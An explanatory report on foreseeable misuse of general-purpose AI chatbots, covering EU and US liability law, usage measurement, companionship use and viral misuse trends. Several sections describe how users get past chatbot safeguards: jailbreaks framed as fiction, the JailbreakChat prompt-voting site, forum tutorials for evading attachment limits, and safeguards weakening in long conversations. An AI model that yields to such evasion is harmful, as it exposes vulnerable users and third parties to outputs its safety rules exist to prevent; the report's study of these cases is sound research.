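# Foreseeable misuse of AI systems and the responsibility of their developers

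## What it means to repurpose an AI system, and when its developer answers for it

People repurpose an AI system when they use it in a way that its developer did not design or market it for, or that the developer's rules forbid. When such a use hurts the user or someone else, a court or regulator may have to decide whether the developer should have expected that use and built the system differently. Product law has dealt with the same problem for decades, in cases about machine tools, vending machines and furniture polish. The problem is harder with general-purpose AI, because one chatbot can do thousands of jobs and its developer has tested only some of them.

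ChatGPT, the chatbot of the US company OpenAI, is a familiar example. People use it for study and office work, and some also confide in it. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that people had turned to ChatGPT for life advice, coaching and support, some of them in acute crisis. A tenth of US adults get emotional support or advice from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that its safeguards against harmful use work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. ChatGPT may at first point a suicidal person to a hotline but, after many messages, give an answer that its safety training should have prevented. People who confide in a chatbot are likely to have such long conversations.

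### Four kinds of repurposing

Cases differ in what the user is trying to do and in what the developer's rules say about it.

*Harmless invention* is a use that nobody planned, that no rule forbids and that harms no one. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI published a story about a person using ChatGPT to train for cycling across Antarctica. Developers like and advertise such uses, and a developer that has advertised a use will struggle to claim later that it never intended it.

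*Off-label use* takes its name from medicine, where a doctor may prescribe an approved drug for a condition that the approval does not cover. The user has an ordinary aim, but the maker has not tested the product for it or obtained approval. Using a general chatbot for therapy is an example. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none for mental health, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. The medical comparison makes this use of chatbots look somewhat safer than it is, since a patient gets an off-label drug through a doctor. Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025), in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, report that large language models, the models behind chatbots, regularly function as mental health tools whatever their developers call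 them. They add that many developers deliberately choose words like "wellness" and "companionship" to avoid medical device rules.

In *careless use*, the user has a permitted aim but does not take the care the task needs. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) describes a lawsuit, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, in which an insurer seeks to recover the costs of meritless court filings that someone prepared with AI. At least one filing cited a case that does not exist. Drafting a legal document with a chatbot is an everyday use, but it is careless to file the draft without checking it.

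*Deliberate evasion* occurs when a user knowingly tries to get around a rule. Users usually do this with a jailbreak, an input written to make a model produce what its safety rules forbid. For example, a user might present a request for dangerous instructions as a scene in a novel. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* notes that such techniques have proven effective against providers' built-in ethical and legal safeguards.

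Lawyers use "misuse" broadly, for any use that is unintended or against the rules, whatever the user's motive. The kind of misuse does not determine who is liable. A developer may be liable for a jailbreak it could easily have blocked, and not liable for an off-label use that nobody could have expected.

### Why intended use is hard to fix

A ladder has a stated purpose and a load limit, and a drug's label lists the conditions it treats, so after an accident anyone can compare what the user did with what the maker wrote. A general-purpose AI system offers much less basis for this comparison. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act describes such a system as one with "the capability to serve a variety of purposes". Yet the Act relies heavily on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. *General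 Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) criticised this reliance while the law was still a proposal, and compared it to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

One approach is to assign responsibility according to how the user chooses to use the system. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reasons that the user of a multi-purpose tool determines its specific use and so defines its intended purpose. If that use is "high-risk", the Act's category for uses that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, the user may take on a provider's obligations. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft's rules forbid using its assistant Copilot to filter job applications, but an employee screens CVs with it anyway. The employer could become the provider of a high-risk system without noticing,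 which one lawyer there calls potentially a "massive time bomb".

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) put more of the burden on the company that sells the tool. If the company's materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples and advertising promote it. In the Copilot example, much would depend on whether Microsoft's sales material matched its ban. The Act defines foreseeable misuse as falling outside the intended purpose, but on the Commission's reading, a provider that describes its product vaguely enough brings foreseeable uses within that purpose. The draft is not binding, and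 EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the planned date for the final version.

US medical device law relies less on the maker's description. The federal rule, reproduced in the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of those responsible for the product's labelling. Their statements can show that intent, and so can the product's design or their knowingly offering it for a purpose that the label omits. Under an exception for off-label medicine, a firm's knowledge that health care providers use its authorised device for another purpose does not by itself prove intent. The wording of that exception does not cover a chatbot that no regulator has authorised and that people consult without a clinician.

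After finding that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness, OpenAI announced a dedicated service in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). Users can connect their medical records to it, but OpenAI states that it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Quincy Martin and Alex Peile reply, in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), that the disclaimer cannot settle what the service is intended for, because the FDA may also look at its actual use and design. The text of the FDA's rule supports them on this point. They also treat the lack of guardrails against diagnosis as a design feature that itself shows intent. That is a bigger step, because by the same logic a general chatbot is intended for nearly everything it does not refuse.

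A developer can define a language model's purpose more precisely by giving the model a smaller role in the product. Steptoe describes UpDoc, an FDA-cleared diabetes app. Patients talk to a language model, but a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose within a plan that the patient's doctor has set.

### The parties

The *developer* builds the system. EU law calls a company a *provider* if it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as a bank that answers customers with a chatbot. A private person who uses a chatbot at home is a *user*, not a deployer, because the European Commission's text excludes personal, non-professional activity.

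Someone between the developer and the deployer often modifies a model by retraining it, removing its safeguards or building it into another product. According to the European Commission, such a party can take on a provider's obligations under the AI Act by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Deployers have lighter duties. Those that use high-risk systems must take measures to follow the provider's instructions, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Act does not require them to anticipate new malicious uses of autonomous agents.

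The *injured third party* may never have touched the system, like the insurer in the Nippon Life case. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which gathered 9,001 AI incidents from public databases, cites earlier research that found the people harmed are often not users. Another party is the *platform* on which a use spreads. In most of the fraud incidents the paper discusses, a user or an outsider misused an AI system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. The victims bear the loss, and the law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. The databases depend on press coverage, so they are better evidence that such cases exist than of how common they are.

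### Three routes to responsibility

A **negligence** claim concerns the developer's conduct, and the injured person must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable developer, and thereby caused the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that AI developers owe this duty to their customers and perhaps to third parties as well. Foreseeability matters because nobody can guard against a danger they had no reason to expect. Some scholars express the standard as a formula, under which a developer is negligent if it fails to take a precaution when P × L > B, where P is the probability of the harm, L its size and B the burden of preventing it. If a misuse has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of damage, the expected loss is $500,000 a year, so under this formula a developer that declines an effective safeguard costing $100,000 a year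 is negligent. Scholars dispute the formula, and for a new kind of misuse P may be little more than a guess.

A developer could defend itself against such a claim under the English *Bolam* rule, by which a professional who follows a practice accepted by a responsible body of colleagues is not negligent. It could also argue that a jailbreak breaks the chain of causation between its work and the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that the developer would then have to identify the user, prove the jailbreak and possibly show that its safeguards were sufficient, which would put the system's design in dispute again.

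Under **strict product liability**, a manufacturer can be liable for an unsafe defect without any proof of negligence, as Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* explains. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, sees this as an advantage for AI cases, because the product can be examined, while a developer's internal practices are often opaque. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

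FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* describes three kinds of product defect in US law, based on the Third Restatement, an influential summary of the case law. A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked rung on a ladder. It matters little for chatbots because every user gets much the same software. A product has a *design defect* if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. *Failure to warn* applies the same test to instructions and warnings. These last two definitions cover only foreseeable risks, so "strict" liability for a design is less strict than the name suggests. Someone harmed after months of confiding in a chatbot could claim both a design defect and a failure to warn, arguing that the developer should have built safeguards that last through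 a long conversation and should have told users that the existing ones weaken.

Misuse bears on whether the product was defective and whether the defect caused the injury, according to In Compliance Magazine's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*. It is not a separate ground for suing, but it can reduce the damages through comparative fault, a rule that divides them by each party's share of the blame.

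Strict liability also requires a product. If a court regards the AI as a service, it asks whether the service met a standard of reasonable conduct, often one borrowed from a profession such as medicine, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame*. *USA Trends and Developments* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026) reports that in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida lawsuit over a chatbot, the court let a strict liability claim proceed because it concerned how the system worked and not the ideas it expressed. In the EU, a revised directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and K&L Gates gives December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

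Under **safety regulation**, an authority can act before anyone is harmed, but it has to show that a rule covers the system and that the company did not meet it. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of both normal use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which it defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. These duties are not yet in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery.

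### From "someone might" to "the developer should have"

All three routes raise the question of which facts make a possible use one that the developer should have designed against. Being able to imagine the use cannot be enough, because almost any use looks predictable after an accident. The developer's knowledge counts for more. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that a risk can be unclear to users and still foreseeable to the people who build the system, and warns against shifting responsibility to users who lack the knowledge to prevent the harm. OpenAI's own account of long conversations shows this kind of knowledge.

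A developer that knows about a use still has to decide what to do about it. In a survey that Newsday reported in September 2026, half of those who took personal or emotional matters to chatbots said that doing so made them feel better when they were stressed or upset. They would lose that benefit if chatbots refused all such conversations. Other designs allow the use and try to make it safer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one in which adults can name a friend or relative whom the company may notify if its systems and reviewers detect a crisis.

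Courts, regulators and company safety teams first need to establish how people use the system and whether a risky use is spreading, because a viral video can draw in people who would never have thought of it themselves. They then need to ask whether a reasonable developer would have expected the use and whether a safer design was feasible at an acceptable cost. Driver-assistance systems in cars and AI image generators have the fullest records of how safeguards perform against determined users. They should consider the user's own rule-breaking only after answering these questions, since a user's fault may reduce a developer's liability without removing it. Misuse discovered after release can create new duties even for a system that was reasonably safe when it went on sale. Any remaining responsibility has to be divided among everyone who contributed to the harm.

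## Finding out what people do with a system

When a chatbot runs on a company's servers, the company holds the fullest record of what people do with it. Outsiders have to rely on surveys, public forums, news reports and whatever the company publishes. Estimates of the same use vary widely. Emotional support makes up about 2% of chatbot use by one count and more than a quarter by another, largely because the researchers counted different things.

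### Conversation logs

People tell chatbots private things, so companies mostly have software read the logs. Anthropic, the US developer of the chatbot Claude, describes its method in *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). A researcher writes a fixed set of questions, such as what task the user is working on. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the questions for each one. The tool, Anthropic Insights, then groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a short description of each cluster. Clusters with too few conversations or accounts are removed. The researcher sees only the descriptions and the counts.

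Because nobody reads the conversations, mistakes are hard to spot. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation and offers no "nothing notable" option, Claude will find a fault every time, however small. The instructions for describing clusters also favour clear statements of harm. This helps researchers find real problems but makes ordinary behaviour sound worse, such as when legal guidance is described as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and warns against treating open-ended clusters as precise measurements. A cluster with an alarming name is worth investigating, but its size is weak evidence of how often the harm occurs.

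Logs also omit some users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the main study of OpenAI's logs, classified a representative sample of conversations up to July 2025. Its co-author David Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the analysis excluded minors. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a regular release that now runs to September 2026, covers only accounts that individuals manage. Outside researchers' studies of Claude data omitted business customers and companies that build Claude into their own products. Figures like these will therefore miss people who use a companionship app that another company has built on a general model.

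AI researchers told the journalist Eileen Guo that companies release only the data they want people to see. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," one said in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. Anthropic partly addressed this complaint with a pilot, described in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*. Three outside groups designed their own studies, each on roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and were free to publish unwelcome results. The company shared most of what the tool found about misuse, but withheld or edited descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. This precaution is sensible, but it means outsiders learn much less about which safeguards failed than about what rule-breakers wanted.

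Other researchers bypass the companies and ask users for their chat histories. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) draws on 2,626 paid volunteers in the US, who supplied more than 1.1 million prompts to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini from July to October 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its main title with the OpenAI study, collected complete histories from people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The AI Observatory, the project that Guo reports on, pools seven existing datasets with 24,521 conversations from 5,000 users. Unlike a random sample of conversations, a complete history lets a researcher follow one person over months or years. But volunteers know that researchers will study what they hand over, and people with something to hide may not volunteer.

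### Surveys, forums, complaints and tests

Researchers can use surveys to reach people whichever chatbot they use and ask why they use it, but surveys are poor at measuring rare behaviour. For *Polling on AI usage* (2026), the research group Epoch AI polled 2,021 US adults from a panel recruited by sampling home addresses, and weighted the answers to match the census. This is a sound way to measure common uses, but if 0.15% of adults did something, only about three people in the sample would have done it, and they might not admit it. Researchers can also combine surveys with analysis of conversations. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI and MIT surveyed heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode through a pop-up and linked their answers to an automated classification of their conversations.

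People describe their use of AI on public forums without being asked. Zao-Sanders (2025), in *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI*, argues that anonymity lets people write about intimate or controversial uses, and that later comments sometimes reveal how things turned out. His ranking of AI uses, compiled from forums, put therapy and companionship first. It appeared months before the headlines about "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions that take hold or worsen during heavy chatbot use. A few people were severely affected, and some of them wrote about it, but he points out that the headlines did not mean millions were affected.

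Reporters can follow a single case much further than a researcher with anonymous logs can, and lawsuits over self-harm have given them documents to work from. Reporters are less reliable on statistics. Relationships and personal reflection account for 1.9% of messages to ChatGPT, but Gizmodo reported that 0.4% of people talked to ChatGPT about these topics. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* correctly gives 0.4% as the share of messages about games and role-play.

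Complaints and abuse reports can reveal harm to people outside the conversation. A log may contain a request to alter a photograph, but the person in the photograph can tell the developer what happened next. Users also flag bad answers, and Anthropic has tested new models on conversations that users sent in through a feedback button. The number of complaints is a poor measure of how common a misuse is, because many victims will not know which system was involved and people who enjoy a forbidden use have no reason to report it.

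Developers also run tests before release. In *red-team tests*, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a related kind of test, with more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Answers from an updated GPT-5 model complied with OpenAI's policy 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the earlier version. OpenAI picked the test cases because they were likely to produce bad answers, so the remaining 9% is not an estimate of how often real conversations about suicide go badly. Such tests show that a failure is possible, and sometimes how easily it happens. Developers have to look at actual use to learn whether people provoke it.

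### Jailbreak communities

Research on jailbreaks began by studying the places where people trade them. In "Do Anything Now", Shen and colleagues collected about 1,400 jailbreak prompts from 131 online communities in 2022 and 2023. The targeted models are long out of date, but the study showed early on that people evaded the rules as a shared hobby and had dedicated places to meet.

One such place was JailbreakChat, a public website that ran from early 2023 to 2024. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes how it worked. People uploaded prompts, the site vetted them briefly, and logged-in users voted them up or down according to whether they worked. The site ranked the prompts by net votes. It collected general-purpose jailbreaks, which a user could combine with almost any forbidden request. A visitor needed no technical skill, because other people had already written and tested the prompts.

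A survey can estimate how many ordinary users try to get around a chatbot's refusals, which counting prompts cannot. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024, chosen to be representative by age, gender and ethnicity, and found that 35.7% used a chatbot at least weekly. They analysed detailed answers from 906 of these regular users. Because many people would not recognise the word "jailbreak", they asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task, and then whether the person had tried to make it produce what it had refused. In total, 114 people had tried once and 117 had tried several times. Together they made up 28% of those who answered the question, or about a quarter of the 906.

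The motives were mostly mild. Exploring the chatbot's limits was a reason for 129 people, entertainment for 121 and finding specific information for 120. Many gave more than one reason. One person was writing a book with a gory scene, and another said the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request. Men were over-represented among those who tried, but gender, age and technical confidence did not reliably predict who would.

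This definition of jailbreaking is very broad. It counts someone who rephrases a wrongly refused question the same as someone who pastes in a prompt built to defeat the safety rules, and Grosse and Ebert themselves doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for all of it. They also measured attempts without checking whether they succeeded. The survey therefore shows that pushing back against a refusal is normal behaviour, but not that a quarter of regular users are dangerous. A developer is wrong to assume that users will accept the first "no". The survey is more than two years old, which matters more for the exact percentage than for the conclusion that pushing back is normal.

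### Companionship, therapy and medical advice

Off-label use is harder to count than evasion because it looks like ordinary conversation. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) was an early attempt to count it. The study started with about 4.5 million conversations, removed those in which people wanted a piece of writing, such as a story or a blog post, and kept roleplay only where the user had sent at least four messages. That left 131,484 "affective" conversations, meaning personal exchanges in which the user had an emotional or psychological need. They included relationship advice, coaching, counselling, companionship and romantic roleplay. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

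Romantic and sexual roleplay alone came to less than 0.1%, but Anthropic attributes this partly to Claude's training, which discourages it, so the figure does not measure demand alone. The same users might behave differently with a chatbot that allows such roleplay, and Anthropic warns that its results may not apply to other products.

A year later, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a wider category, conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It started with a million conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000, of which about 38,000 fit this category. Of those, 27% concerned health and wellness, which is roughly 10,000 conversations, or 1.6% of the filtered sample. Some involved medication doses or the care of infants, although Claude is not designed to give medical guidance.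 Some users said they had come to Claude because they could not get or afford a professional.

The table also includes results from the survey in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), which asked people what they discuss with ChatGPT, and a broad category from *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's summary of its own usage study.

| Source | What the percentage is a share of | What counted | Result |
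|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT messages | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| OpenAI, usage summary | ChatGPT use | "Expressing": personal reflection, exploration and play | 11% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude conversations | Affective conversations | 2.9% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude conversations, filtered for unique users | Personal guidance of every kind | about 6% |
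| Zao-Sanders | Uses described on forums | Therapy and companionship | about 4% |
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | US adults | Emotional support or advice from chatbots | 10% |
| *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* | Survey respondents | Mental health support from ChatGPT | 26.7% |
| *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* | Survey respondents | Health and wellness advice from ChatGPT | 47.0% |

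Much of the spread arises because some studies count messages and others count people. Suppose that 100 people each send 50 messages a week, and that 20 of them use five of those messages to discuss a personal problem. Those messages are 100 out of 5,000, or 2% of the traffic, but 20% of the people sent them. A log study that counts messages and a survey that counts people could therefore both be right. Surveys also tend to ask whether someone has done something ever, or at any time in a long period, so a single conversation months ago is enough for a yes.

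Definitions explain much of the remaining difference. OpenAI's figures of 1.9% and 11% come from the same research, but the 11% category includes play and exploration as well as personal troubles. Anthropic's figure rose from 2.9% to 6% in a year, but the first study was about emotional need and the second also included questions about careers and money, so the rise does not show that use doubled. Memory and embarrassment also distort self-reports, and automated classifiers misclassify some conversations. The share of users is usually more relevant to a developer deciding whom a safeguard has to protect, while the share of messages is more useful for estimating how much computing or human review the safeguard would need.

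Teenagers are a serious gap in this evidence. Roughly a third of them use AI chatbots for socialising or relationships, according to research by the US non-profit Common Sense Media, cited by Gizmodo. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's headline figures can be used to check that number, because OpenAI's main usage study excluded minors and Claude's website is for adults only.

### How a work tool becomes a companion

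The best account of how people come to use a general assistant as a partner comes from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) collected the forum's 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 and used a language model to sort them. In 10.2% of posts, the relationship had developed unintentionally from practical work with a chatbot, compared with 6.5% in which the user had set out to find a companion. ChatGPT and other OpenAI systems were the partner in 36.7% of posts, while the purpose-built companion apps Replika and Character.AI were the partner in 1.6% and 2.6%.

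Fans of Replika have a forum of their own, which partly explains that last result. The percentages are shares of popular posts, so they don't measure what proportion of the forum's members, let alone of ChatGPT's users, has an AI partner. Agreement between the first language model and a second one given the same sorting task was only moderate. Even so, evidence from a different product, gathered by a different method, also shows an intended use leading to an unintended one. Anthropic noticed in its logs that long coaching or counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship, though the person had come for something else.

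A quarter of the posts reported a clear net benefit and 3.0% a net harm, while 9.5% acknowledged emotional dependency and 1.7% mentioned suicidal thoughts. Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out the selection bias in these figures, because someone who is happy with an AI partner has more reason to join such a forum, and someone badly harmed may have left it. When OpenAI changed its models, some members grieved as if a partner had died. Experienced members also wrote tutorials for getting around limits on emotional attachment, which turned an off-label use into evasion, although nobody involved meant any harm.

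### Small percentages of a very large number

In October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many of its users were in distress. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users were in more than one of these groups.

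The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* worked out what this means for roughly 800 million weekly users. For suicidal planning or intent, the sum is:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

The same method gives an estimate of 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Harvard Business Review's *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026* reports that ChatGPT has since reached 900 million regular users. If the rate had stayed the same and all of them were active weekly, the first of the two estimates would now be 1.35 million. A use that makes up a tiny share of traffic can still involve as many people as live in a large city.

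The estimate is fragile, as OpenAI stresses. When a condition is this rare, even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand users, it would add about 800,000 people to the count. It will also miss people who only hint at their intentions or never mention them. The weekly figure is also not a yearly total, because different people will be in crisis in different weeks.

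By this figure, over a million people a week may reach a point at which the quality of ChatGPT's answer matters a great deal, and a failure in 1% of those cases would affect about 12,000 people. The figure does not show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of the people counted would have had suicidal thoughts without it, and some may have found the conversation helpful.

### Weighing the evidence

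A single screenshot, if genuine, shows that something happened once. The evidence is stronger when many people do the same thing independently. *AICompanionBench* (2026) gathered 43,851 conversation snippets that people had posted on the Replika forum between January 2021 and January 2026. They came from 7,074 users, an average of about six each, which makes it unlikely that a handful of enthusiasts produced the pattern. Forum members are not fully independent, though, because they learn from each other. Finding the same behaviour on a second product, or among people who have never visited the forum, is therefore stronger evidence.

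It also matters whether a use persists. The Replika posts span five years, which is too long for a passing fashion. If people keep returning to a use after the developer has changed the model, the developer learns something about its users, whereas a use that disappears with the next update may only have exploited a bug. Replika's makers intended it for companionship, so the posts, though good evidence of what people want from a chatbot, are weaker evidence of what they do with one built for office work.

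The easier a rare use is to copy, the faster it could become common. A jailbreak that takes an expert three weeks will probably stay rare until somebody posts a version that others can paste, and a social media challenge can spread a stunt in a similar way. Confiding in a chatbot needs no instructions, since anyone who can use it for a cover letter can use it to talk about a divorce. A developer that sees a few people doing so therefore has little reason to expect the number to stay small.

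The more serious the reported harm, the less evidence a developer should wait for. How common a use is hardly matters if it is harmless, but when a few credible reports describe deaths or serious injuries, waiting for surveys to detect the pattern would be reckless, since a poll of 2,000 people might never detect it. The developer still needs evidence that connects the harm to the use. A single case in which someone who was already ill also used a chatbot is a reason to investigate, and further cases with similar conversations would make the connection more convincing.

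Developers often object that forums give a distorted picture of ordinary use, and they are right about frequency. Therapy and companionship ranked first in Zao-Sanders's list with only about 4% of his data, because he divided the rest among more than a hundred other uses. Someone who read only the headline might have thought that most people used AI as a therapist. The top posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI are also unrepresentative, because they come only from people who joined the forum and were chosen by other members' votes.

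But a developer can count how common a use is in its own logs. It can use the forum to learn what to look for: what people are trying to do, how they got started, what they do when the chatbot refuses, and what happened to them afterwards. The objection is strongest when a search of the logs finds almost nothing and no one reports harm. It is much weaker when the developer has hundreds of millions of users and finds the use in its logs, even at a fraction of a percent.

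It also matters whether the developer saw the evidence. A company can't overlook its own study the way it might overlook a post on an obscure forum. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) called Anthropic's report on affective use the company's first formal acknowledgment that people use Claude for emotional support. After that report, Anthropic could no longer say it had not expected this use, even though it maintains that it did not design Claude for it. OpenAI is in the same position. When it published its distress estimates, it also announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models.

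## Judging what a viral trend says about future misuse

Most people who confide in a chatbot start doing so on their own. Viral stunts spread faster, because each person who tries one can film it and show thousands of others how to do it. A developer whose product appears in such videos has to judge whether many more people will copy the stunt or mostly just watch it. The best evidence comes from trends involving medicines, detergent and cars, because injury and theft records from before the videos allow a comparison.

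### How a stunt spreads

A risky trend usually starts with a short video of someone doing something that viewers can repeat with things they own or can easily buy. *Risky Business on TikTok* (Schafer, Khan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 45 videos of hazardous challenges and found that people reused the same sounds, visual templates and hashtags. TikTok's recommendation algorithm then put the videos in the "For You" feed, where users see them without searching. A video's reach depended mainly on how long people watched and whether they finished it, then on shares, comments and saves. Some viewers copy the stunt and film themselves, which gives the algorithm more videos to recommend.

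Taking the videos down does not reliably keep the challenges off TikTok. The platform later banned 19 of them (42%), including eating laundry pods and overdosing on the allergy drug Benadryl, but users re-uploaded videos of all 19. The study cannot show how many viewers tried a stunt or were hurt. It also cannot show that the algorithm favours dangerous videos, because the sample contained no harmless ones for comparison.

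Ordinary users can spread a trend widely. *A content analysis of the Orbeez® Gel Blaster injury challenge on TikTok* covers 125 videos, collected in October 2022, about gel blasters, toy guns that fire water beads. In the challenge, people fired these guns at others, often strangers without eye protection. Together the videos had more than 255 million views, although 70% of their creators were ordinary users. Likes, comments and shares came to 10.2% of views, compared with a TikTok average of 5.7%. Few videos urged viewers to do anything except follow the creator.

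Those views are a poor measure of how many people were injured. Only 27 of the videos showed someone shooting at people, while others showed people shooting at objects or loading the toy. Representatives of Gel Blaster, a brand of these toys, had posted 34 of the videos, so some of the 255 million views were of advertising. The researchers cite 36 serious eye injuries from gel pellets in two other studies, which shows how severe the harm can be but not how much of it the trend caused. The 34 company videos suggest that the manufacturer was in a good position to see what its customers were doing.

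### What injury records show about cause

*Impact of social media “challenges” on poison center case volume* (Marshall, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) compared the timing of four challenges with reports to US poison centres. The challenges involved swallowing diphenhydramine (the drug in Benadryl), laundry pods, nutmeg or cinnamon. The researchers dated each challenge by the peak in Google searches for it, then counted reports about school-aged children from three months before the peak to three months after. Reports rose around the peak for every substance. Of the 2,169 people in the study, 979 had a moderate health effect and 137 had a major one.

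Only 266 of the children in this total had misused or abused diphenhydramine, the category that best fits a challenge. Nearly three-quarters, 1,609, had taken it with suicidal intent. Suicidal ingestions peaked a month or two after misuse did. Publicity about the drug's dangers may have given some children the idea, but self-harm among young people was also rising for other reasons.

Timing is weak evidence of cause. A news story about a teenager in hospital makes people search for the challenge, and it may also make parents and doctors quicker to call a poison centre. Marshall and colleagues state that their study does not establish cause. Comparing the drug with a similar one that featured in no challenge would be more convincing.

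In a research summary published by the American Academy of Pediatrics (2025), trainee paediatrician Noelia Swymeler estimated how many reports of harm from diphenhydramine (Benadryl) there would have been without the Benadryl challenge. She used US reports to the FDA about people aged 10 to 25, from January 2013 to April 2020, to forecast the numbers up to the end of 2024. Her forecasts ranged from about two to seven reports a month. Actual reports exceeded them several times, including in two months each of 2020, 2023 and 2024. The highest yearly total was 73, in 2023, followed by 62 in 2020, the year the challenge appeared.

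A forecast is a better baseline than the three months before a peak, but there were only 413 reports in twelve years. Monthly totals ranged from 0 to 16 before the challenge existed, so one high month proves little. Swymeler cautions that the increase may not be directly due to the challenge.

The later peaks suggest that the misuse did not end with the first wave of videos. TikTok had removed videos of the challenge by October 2020, according to University of Utah Pharmacy Services' *Diphenhydramine (Benadryl)* (2020). But Children's Minnesota's *What parents need to know about the Benadryl Challenge on social media*, updated in June 2026, describes another rise in poison-centre reports about teenagers and the drug.

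In September 2020 the FDA warned, without waiting for such statistics, that high doses of the drug could cause heart problems, seizures, coma or death, and cited news reports of teenagers in emergency rooms (FDA, 2020). The drug's manufacturers had notice of the misuse from that point at the latest, even though nobody had established how much of it the videos caused.

### When publicity runs ahead of injuries

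In 2021 the consultancy Praesidio Safeguarding surveyed teenagers in ten countries for TikTok, and 0.3% said they had taken part in a challenge they considered really dangerous. TikTok had an interest in a low figure, and teenagers may not admit to a stunt or recognise it as dangerous. The survey is still good evidence that a typical teenager does not take part in such challenges, but a manufacturer has to plan for the few who do.

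Some viral trends cause alarm even though hardly anyone takes part in them. In September 2022 the FDA warned against cooking chicken in NyQuil, a cold medicine, which people had done in a few online videos. TikTok told BuzzFeed News that its users had searched for the recipe five times on the day before the warning and about 7,000 times on a day the following week. In 2019, British newspapers and schools warned parents about the "Momo challenge", in which a frightening character supposedly told children to hurt themselves. Children's charities said they had no evidence that anyone had been harmed and that the publicity was itself a risk.

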